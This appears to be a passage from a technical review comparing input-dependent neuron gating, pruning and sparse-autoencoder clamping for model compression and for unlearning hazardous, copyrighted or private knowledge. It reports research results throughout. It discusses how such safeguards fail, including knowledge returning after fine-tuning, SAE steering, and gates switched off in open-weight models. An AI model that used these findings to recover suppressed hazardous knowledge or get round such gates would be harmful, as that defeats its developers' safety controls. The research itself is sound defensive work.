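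Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations of (6, 8, 0) on one token and (0, 0.6, 0.8) on the next. Dividing each list by its length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the scores are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8. If GRIFFIN keeps two neurons, it drops the first, even though its activation of 6 is far larger than either of the third neuron's activations. The division prevents a few tokens with large activations from determining the whole mask.

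GRIFFIN works because neurons that are relatively active on some tokens of a text tend to be relatively active on its other tokens. In most layers, different texts had little overlap in their most active neurons.

### The same rule, fixed or per input

Dong and colleagues also used their scoring rule to choose a fixed mask, so theirs is one of the cleanest comparisons. They switched off half the feed-forward neurons while models wrote short summaries of news articles. The table shows Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

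| How the neurons were chosen | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 27.15 | 26.86 |
| Fixed, by the size of their weights | 9.71 | 1.49 |
| Fixed, by average score over all the prompts | 23.28 | 22.48 |
| Once per 16 articles, by score | 23.75 | 24.37 |
| Once per article, by score | 24.75 | 25.86 |

Choosing neurons for each article avoided 38% of the loss that the better fixed mask caused in Llama 2 and 77% in Gemma. That mask was a strong baseline because the researchers had chosen it using the test prompts.

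In Gemma, choosing neurons for each article beat the weight-based mask by 24 points, but 21 of those points came from the better scoring rule and only about three from adapting to the article. Comparing only against the weight-based mask would therefore have greatly overstated the benefit of adapting. Nadeem and colleagues' comparison of gating with pruning could have the same problem.

*Reduced Matrix Multiplication* (2026) compares a method that selects parts of the network from the current activations with a fixed version and with a random selection that also keeps changing. The fixed version did worse than the activation-based one, especially under heavy pruning. The random selection did much worse, so changing the mask often is not enough by itself. The random selection serves the same purpose as shuffling a behaviour gate's decisions.

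### Matching the mask to the kind of text

In *Probe Pruning*, Le, Diao and colleagues (2025) chose a new mask for each batch of 20 texts. Before each block, their system picks one text with a large hidden state, runs half of its tokens through the block, and combines the resulting activations with a running average from earlier texts. It then keeps the highest-scoring neurons. The extra step takes about 1.5% as much computation as an ordinary run.

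The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with only feed-forward neurons pruned and no retraining. FLAP and Wanda-sp are fixed methods. Accuracy is an average over seven tests, mostly of common sense.

| Method | Perplexity, 20% pruned | Accuracy (%), 20% pruned | Perplexity, 40% pruned | Accuracy (%), 40% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAP | 10.0 | 62.5 | 18.5 | 53.6 |
| Wanda-sp | 10.0 | 61.3 | 18.4 | 53.3 |
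| Probe Pruning | 9.3 | 63.4 | 14.9 | 58.9 |

The unpruned model had a perplexity of 6.8 and an accuracy of 65.6%. At 40% sparsity, the largest difference was on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that need some stored knowledge. The unpruned model scored 61.7%, Probe Pruning 57.4% and the better fixed method 47.0%.

These methods use different scoring rules, but Le and colleagues also tested their rule with a fixed mask. With 40% of both the attention and feed-forward blocks removed from Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 29.7 with the fixed mask and 16.8 with masks chosen for each batch.

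Much of that improvement may come from matching the mask to the kind of text rather than to each batch. The researchers had chosen the fixed masks using general web text. Using Wikipedia text to choose FLAP's mask lowered FLAP's perplexity from 38.9 to 18.5, close to Probe Pruning's 16.8. So a fixed mask can do nearly as well as an adaptive one if the model will see only one kind of text and the developer knows which.

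Combining the two approaches can work better than either alone. Kim, Lee and Do (2026), in *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference*, permanently removed some of Llama 2 7B's weights and skipped others according to the input. Perplexity was lowest when each method removed a moderate share, around 30% to 40%. Removing 40% permanently and then skipping 30% of the rest gives a total sparsity of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%. Part of the benefit may come from using different units, since the permanent method removed single weights and the adaptive one skipped whole columns. But the result also suggests that some weights matter for hardly any input, so deleting them does little harm.

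### When both models are retrained

Retraining can restore some of what pruning removes, which makes comparisons harder to interpret. In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate 302-million-parameter model to read the prompt and choose which neurons the main model would use for the whole reply. In a main model with 9 billion parameters, the smaller model kept 27% of the feed-forward neurons in each layer (6,656 of 24,576), which left about 3 billion parameters in use.

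They compared this system with a 3-billion-parameter model made by fixed pruning of a larger one.

| Test | Unpruned 9B (%) | Fixed pruning (%) | Chosen per prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.8 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| Coding, average of three tests | 44.2 | 37.7 | 42.0 |
| MATH, competition problems | 37.3 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 81.7 | 80.8 | 78.9 |
| WinoGrande, resolving ambiguous pronouns | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.0 |

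Choosing neurons for each prompt did better than fixed pruning on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge here, but worse on following exact instructions and resolving pronouns. The 2.7-point gap on MMLU is too large to be sampling noise because the test has so many questions.

However, the two systems were trained differently. Only the fixed model had the advantage of learning from the predictions of a 12-billion-parameter teacher. But the per-prompt system could keep training all 9 billion of its parameters, while the fixed model had only 3 billion left to train. *DOT-MoE* (2026) describes this loss of capacity as a general weakness of permanently removing whole neurons. The comparison therefore shows which finished system performs better when both use the same amount of compute to run, not how much of one model's original knowledge each mask preserves.

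### Facts suffer more than fluency

Under heavy pruning without retraining, choosing neurons by context preserves plausible language much better than it preserves factual knowledge. In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) pruned 70% of the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, DART, keeps the neurons with the largest total squared activations over a stretch of text and prunes less in sensitive layers. They compared it with Wanda, a fixed pruning method, and with Deja Vu's predictors.

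| Test | Unpruned (%) | Wanda, fixed (%) | Deja Vu (%) | DART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible ending | 79.3 | 45.0 | 26.7 | 64.6 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 83.1 | 67.8 | 42.1 | 66.2 |
| MMLU | 66.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 34.1 |
| MedMCQA, medical questions | 56.7 | 25.7 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

Guessing scores 25% on all of these tests except BoolQ. On HellaSwag, DART preserved 73% of the original model's margin over guessing, and Wanda preserved 37%. On MMLU, DART preserved 22% and Wanda 11%. DART's advantage on MMLU has little practical use because most of the knowledge was inaccessible with either mask.

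The comparison with Wanda doesn't isolate the effect of choosing neurons for each input, because the two methods also remove different things. Wanda removes individual weights, so every neuron remains in a weakened form, while DART removes whole neurons. Deja Vu's scores also show that an input-dependent choice can be worse than a fixed one if the predictor is poor. Liu, Wang and colleagues developed Deja Vu for OPT, where it is much easier to predict which activations will be zero.

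Tyagi and colleagues suggest that specialised knowledge depends on a small share of the neurons. Another possible reason is that a neuron needed to recall an answer may be barely active while the model reads the question, so a mask based on average activity would remove it just before the model has to produce the answer.

### How often does the mask need to change?

One mask per task often works nearly as well as one per question. Hou and colleagues also gave their predictor a short description of each task, such as answering history questions, and used the resulting mask for every question in that task. Across six groups of MMLU subjects, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 63.2% accuracy with these task masks and 64.2% with a separate mask for each question. The largest drop was in history, from 78.0% to 74.7%.

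Masks for different topics are less interchangeable. In the later layers, the masks for mathematics and physics shared many neurons but differed from those for history and law. Tyagi and colleagues switched off half the feed-forward neurons based on prompts from one MMLU subject, then tested the model on others. On most subjects, the mask chosen from that subject's own prompts worked best, though masks for related mathematical subjects often transferred well. This is direct evidence that neurons that contribute little in one context can matter in another.

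Seeing a neuron idle on a few tokens is no reason to delete it, because nearly every neuron is idle on some tokens. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) reports that even when a method skips only 10% of neurons per token, hardly any stay active throughout a long text. The same would be true if the method chose that 10% at random for each token, since a neuron would then have a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, of staying active for 100 tokens.

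A mask chosen from the prompt can also become unsuitable when the reply changes topic. Tyagi and colleagues asked a model to write about electric cars and then about Italian food. After the 100th token, while the model was still writing about cars, they chose half of its feed-forward neurons to keep and switched off the rest. The model finished the first topic fluently, but for the second it produced only headings such as "Italian Cuisine Explanation (continued)".

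Restoring the neurons at token 400 let the model write normally about Italian food, but restoring them at token 500 left it repeating headings. By then, the repeated headings were part of the text it was continuing. This is a single example, but it suggests that a behaviour gate can also reopen too late to restore normal writing.

DART therefore checks for changes of topic by comparing recent attention outputs with those from when it chose the mask. On 500 multi-topic prompts, with half the neurons switched off, updating the mask raised the overlap with the unpruned model's replies (ROUGE-L) from 0.27 to 0.38. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) also updates its masks periodically, because keeping them fixed during generation works poorly for models that reason at length.

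### Why a behaviour gate is a harder test

A compression mask switches off neurons that contribute little to the current text, so that the output barely changes. Behaviour suppression is meant to change the output, so its gate switches off neurons that contribute to the behaviour being suppressed.

Suppose the size of a neuron's contribution is 0.1 on a recipe, 5 on an insult and 3 on an article about the history of a slur.

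| Text | Contribution | Compression mask | Ideal behaviour gate | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.1 | Off | On | Off |
| Insult | 5 | On | Off | Off |
| History of a slur | 3 | On | On | Off |

The compression studies support the argument against deletion in this example. A neuron can be idle on the recipe yet needed for the article, so switching it off everywhere does avoidable damage. But compression leaves the neuron on for the insult, so these studies don't show whether a model can lose the neuron's contribution of 5 on the insult and still write an accurate, coherent reply.

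Choosing neurons for each input is also easier for compression than for controlling behaviour. A compression mask can use activation size directly, because the aim is to remove small contributions. A behaviour gate can't rely on activation size alone to distinguish the insult from the article, because the neuron is strongly active on both.

The size of the benefit doesn't carry over to behaviour edits either, because compression studies switch off 20% to 85% of the neurons or weights, while an edit against a behaviour may target fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. In Llama 3 8B, Probe Pruning beat FLAP by 5.3 points of accuracy at 40% sparsity but by only 0.9 at 20%. If that trend continued, gating a few typical neurons would preserve almost no more knowledge than deleting them. But neurons chosen for a behaviour may not be typical. A fixed compression mask removes the neurons that matter least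 on average, whereas these may matter a great deal for other behaviours, as the truthfulness neurons in Llama 3.1 8B did.

Compression methods could help a developer predict this loss before deleting anything. The developer could run GRIFFIN's scoring rule on a wide range of harmless prompts and count how often it would keep the neurons linked to the behaviour. A neuron that the rule almost never keeps is probably safe to delete. If the rule keeps a neuron mainly on certain topics, such as medicine or religion, a gate could preserve the most on those topics, and its detector most needs testing there.

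## If the aim is to remove knowledge, is a gate enough?

A gate leaves knowledge in the weights and only stops the model from using it. This helps when a developer wants to stop a behaviour and keep everything else, because the neurons can be restored afterwards, but it is a fault when the knowledge itself should be gone. For example, a person may ask a company to erase their private details, a publisher may demand the removal of a copyrighted book, or a developer may not want a model to have expert knowledge of dangerous viruses.

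### Suppressing knowledge or removing it

Machine unlearning is the usual name for making a trained model forget something. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the term too loosely. They would reserve it for cases where the developer names the exact training data to forget, F, and the result is almost the same as a model trained from scratch without F:

distance(edited model, model trained without F) ≤ τ,

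where τ is a small tolerance. The distance can compare the models' weights or their behaviour.

Requiring a model to behave as if it had never seen the data is a demanding standard. Suppose a company trained a model on worked maths solutions it had no right to use. Blocking those solutions isn't enough if the model keeps a general skill it learned only from them. Refusing every related question can also fail the standard, because a model that never saw the data might still give partly correct answers.

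Yoon and colleagues classify interventions made while the model is running as filtering rather than removal, so a gate isn't unlearning in their sense. Deleting neurons isn't necessarily unlearning either, since the damaged model may not resemble one that never saw the data. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Experiments can't settle whether a filter could satisfy that right, because that is a legal question.

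Hazardous knowledge is harder to define as a set of training texts, because a model may infer it from ordinary biology. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed. A gate could suppress a capability if users could not bypass it.

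### Sparse autoencoders

Most gated approaches to unlearning suppress features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that re-expresses a hidden state h as a sum of more specific parts:

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction in the hidden state, each f is the activation of one feature, and b is a constant. Training optimizes the SAE to reconstruct h accurately while keeping most features at or near zero. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B turns 2,304 coordinates into about 16,000 features, of which roughly 60 to 140 are active on an average token, depending on the version.

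A feature can mix several concepts, as neurons can, even though it is hoped to represent only one. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) found a feature with a label about flowers that also responded to text about viruses replicating.

Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value. To move a feature from f to −c, the system adds (−c − f) × v to the hidden state. If f is 3 and c is 20, it subtracts 23v. Subtracting 3v would remove the feature's contribution, so the other 20v pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction.

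### Clamping each feature separately

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, chose features that were often active on texts related to bioweapons and rarely active on Wikipedia. Their rule was

f' = −c if f > 0, and f' = f otherwise.

Later papers call this static clamping, although it does have a condition. The condition checks a single feature at a single token, much like the range gates in NeuronLens, without checking whether the text as a whole is hazardous.

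One test question asked why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. A feature for natural selection was active on the correct answer. Setting this feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the older Gemma 2B still chose the correct answer with over 99% probability. Setting it to about −20 made the model choose a particular wrong answer with over 99% probability. A model that had simply lost the knowledge would be more likely to spread its guesses over the four options.

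The researchers also kept the selected features as triggers but pushed the hidden state in random directions instead of the features' own. Gemma 2 2B forgot much less, so the features' directions mattered in that model. In the older model, random directions worked just as well, which suggests that the features mainly detected biology and that any large push would have disrupted the answer.

Clamping several features could make a model forget as much as RMU does, which fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces hidden states pointing in a random direction. But clamping had similar or larger side effects.

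### Stricter conditions for clamping

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, noticed that features are rarely exactly zero, so Farrell and colleagues' rule could trigger on meaningless traces of activity. Their first variant, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly above zero. Their second, Refusal Clamp, is triggered when any of ten hazard features exceeds 0.05. It then sets a different feature, automatically labeled as related to refusal, to −500.

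The table shows accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, where guessing earns 25% on both tests.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | Four MMLU subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Both gates suppressed slightly more of the target knowledge than RMU, a permanent edit, but RMU retained more of the other knowledge. The MMLU subjects had 725 questions in total, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.8 points, so Clamp Prime's small loss could be noise.

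Khoriaty and colleagues rank Refusal Clamp first because of how they combine the scores. They multiply the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps on MMLU by the share it loses on WMDP, which gives 0.82 for Refusal Clamp and 0.81 for RMU. A developer who cared more about general knowledge would choose RMU.

The name Refusal Clamp is also misleading. A strongly negative value should push the model away from refusing, and when the researchers tried to extract a hazardous answer, the model wrote gibberish. The low WMDP score may therefore mean that the model broke down on those questions rather than declined to answer them.

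### Judging the whole text

The dynamic guardrails of Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, add a detector for the whole text. The system counts the tokens on which at least one hazard feature is active and divides by the length of the text:

ρ = tokens with an active hazard feature / all tokens.

If ρ is above a threshold, the system clamps every hazard feature at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. With a threshold of 20%, for example, a 40-token question with 14 such tokens has a ρ of 35% and triggers the clamp, while one with two has a ρ of 5% and does not. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of a sample of Wikipedia texts fell at or below it, so about one such text in twenty triggers a false alarm.

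They tested the system on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options. The original model therefore scores 100% on both tests, and the results can't be compared with those of Khoriaty and colleagues.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | Four MMLU subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 |
| Static clamping (Farrell and colleagues) | 59.2 | 99.0 |
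| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 |

The guardrails lowered MMLU performance only on questions about human ageing, the subject closest to biology. But the test used only 305 MMLU questions, all of which the model answered reliably beforehand, so it would miss damage to knowledge that the model recalls less reliably.

When Muhamed and colleagues also ran their own features without the whole-text condition, clamp strengths above 100 reduced MMLU accuracy. Adding the condition kept accuracy above 99%, and the model forgot at least as much. This supports the earlier finding from range masking that a condition helps in itself. But the condition doesn't explain the whole lead over Farrell and colleagues, because the new features also suppressed more than the old ones under static clamping.

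In a harder experiment, the gate left some of the targeted knowledge in place. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the Harry Potter books, then tried to make it forget them while keeping what it knew from a fan encyclopedia. The score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, and the encyclopedia score rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. But the score for reciting the books word for word fell only from 15.8 to 8.7.

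The gated model also failed a privacy test, which measures how easily an outsider can tell that the books were in the training data, compared with a model that wasn't trained on them. A score within 5 points of zero passes. The original model scored −98.8 and the gated one −23.2, so the gated model's output still showed signs of the books even though it could hardly answer questions about them. Gradient ascent, which fine-tunes a model to predict the unwanted text badly, passed with −1.6 but reduced the encyclopedia score to 0.6.

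### Forgetting one person

A privacy request usually covers much less than a whole subject such as biology. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tried to remove models' knowledge of particular writers in TOFU, a collection of questions about invented writers, while keeping knowledge of the others. Their method is called SCALPEL, but it is unrelated to Fu and colleagues' weight adjustment of the same name.

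Ordinary SAEs did badly at this because their training rewards explaining whatever varies most. In a small Qwen model, the strongest patterns in the background text had about 329 times the energy (a measure of how widely activations spread) of the strongest patterns left in the forgotten authors' texts after removing that background. Modelling style and question format therefore reduces an SAE's training loss far more than isolating one author does.

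Zehavi and colleagues added a training objective that makes the SAE represent paraphrases of facts about the same author similarly, and differently from texts to be retained. They measured each feature's selectivity, which is its average activation on text about the author divided by its average activation on background text. For the five best features per author, mean selectivity rose from about 1.9 with an ordinary SAE to 24.5 with the added objective.

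SCALPEL subtracts the chosen features when they are active. In three small models, it balanced forgetting and retention much better than ordinary SAEs did, and it was competitive with RMU. Better features make the gate more precise, but Zehavi and colleagues stress that SCALPEL doesn't erase the trace in the parameters, so the author's details stay in the model.

### Training the condition into the weights

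A permanent edit can also act differently on different texts. CRISP fine-tunes the model to keep hazard features low on hazardous biology texts, and penalises any change to the hidden state on ordinary biology texts. The finished model runs without a detector or an SAE.

| Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP biology (%) | School and college biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
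| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |

CRISP reduced scores on neighbouring biology by less than three points, compared with nine for RMU, so a developer doesn't always need a gate to suppress knowledge selectively. But it also made the model's writing on biology less fluent, lowering the fluency score from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2. Ashuach and colleagues don't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. CRISP changes the weights permanently, but the model may still contain the information and just not output it.

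### Does deleted knowledge stay deleted?

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) used neuron deletion for unlearning. They scored each neuron by its average absolute activation on text to forget, divided by the same average on text to retain, and deleted the highest-scoring neurons. In OPT-6.7B, deleting enough neurons to reduce accuracy at predicting computer code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. When code accuracy was reduced by 80%, general accuracy fell by 20%.

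Pochinkov and Schoots also applied the method to toxicity. Deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama 2 7B reduced toxic comments from 1.5% to 0.0% of a sample of 1,000. MMLU fell from 33.6% to 33.0%, and perplexity rose from 7.90 to 7.94. This permanent edit also did little damage, although a model that scores so close to guessing on MMLU has little knowledge to lose. They expected deletion to remove a behaviour more thoroughly than other methods, but they didn't test whether it came back after retraining.

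In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested whether small language models could relearn a concept after the neurons linked to it were deleted. The models had been trained to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. The researchers deleted the half of the neurons most strongly linked to place names, then retrained the models. DistilBERT's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion and returned to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The representation of place names tended to move to earlier layers and to neurons that already represented something similar. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well.

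The result shows that a model can rebuild an ability without the original neurons, but not that the knowledge had survived. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model may have relearned them. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the chosen ones, which casts doubt on how well the method found the important neurons in that model.

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) found a similar recovery in a larger model. They physically removed 35% of the feed-forward neurons from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and its score on a programming test fell from 85.4% to 43.3%. Fine-tuning on code raised it to 68.3%. They had removed the neurons least specific to code, so this too is evidence that the model compensated for missing neurons, not that deleted knowledge returned.

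Whether a deleted neuron can itself recover depends on how the developer deleted it. During training, the update to a neuron's output vector is proportional to its activation, and the update to its reading vector depends on its output vector. If the edit sets both vectors and any bias to zero, both updates are zero, so the neuron stays dead and other neurons have to take over its function. If the edit zeroes only the output vector, as Lazaridis and colleagues did to stop repetition loops, the neuron still activates, and later fine-tuning can restore its output.

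A better test of removal is to retrain the model on data that doesn't contain the target. If the model then recovers the target, the knowledge was never fully removed, because the new data couldn't have taught it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that language models tended to recover unlearned content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports the same result when the target was a logical clause and the later training used unrelated clauses.

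Another test avoids retraining. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers and then steered SAE features to bring the forgotten classes back. For most of the methods, much of the information returned, so it must still have been inside the networks.

Studies of the edited weights suggest why. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning barely changed the hidden states in the first two-thirds of the layers. It mainly altered those in the last layers, where the model turns its internal representations into words. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn during unlearning to suppress the expression of the target knowledge. Such an edit works much like a gate built into the weights.

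These later studies mostly examined unlearning by further training, so they don't show how often knowledge survives when neurons are deleted. A direct test would be to delete the neurons linked to a set of facts in a current language model, fine-tune the model on text that never mentions those facts, and check whether it can produce them again.

### Who controls the model

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether a gate prevents relearning in a setting like a hosted service, where customers can fine-tune a model but the company runs it. They fine-tuned several versions directly on the hazardous WMDP questions. Without the gate, the RMU model recovered quickly and eventually scored higher than the original model after the same fine-tuning. The original model's accuracy rose only gradually behind the gate. The RMU model behind the gate stayed near 25%, the level of guessing, through all ten passes.

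In this test, the gate lasted longer than RMU's edit to the weights. Fine-tuning changed the weights RMU had edited, but the hazard features still responded to hazardous text, so the gate kept working. The gate only protects a model while the company controls how it is run, because anyone running a model with open weights can switch the gate off. A company that releases the weights therefore has to rely on changing them, and current methods give little assurance that such changes are irreversible.

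### Correcting mistakes

A gate is easier to correct than a deletion. If it blocks legitimate questions, the developer can raise the threshold or drop a feature, and if a removal request was mistaken, they can remove the gate. New requests are also easy to add. When Muhamed and colleagues processed four batches of news articles in sequence, the gated model kept its balance of forgetting and retention, while the fine-tuning methods did more damage with each batch.

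In return, the gate has to run on every request, and someone has to monitor it for false alarms and misses. If a software update leaves the gate out, the model immediately regains access to everything the gate was blocking.

A permanent edit needs no detector and can't be left out by accident. But if the edit damages medical knowledge, for example, the developer usually needs the original weights to undo it. Retraining can restore some ability, but it takes compute and may not make the model behave as it did before.

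A company can keep a backup of the original weights so that it can reverse an edit made to reduce bias or toxicity. If the edit is meant to erase private data, however, the backup still contains that data, so the company has to choose between being able to reverse the edit and being able to say that the data is gone. It could delay deleting the backup until it has tested the edited model, but the tests would have to check for the loss of knowledge that should have survived and for private details that return under paraphrased questions or after unrelated fine-tuning.
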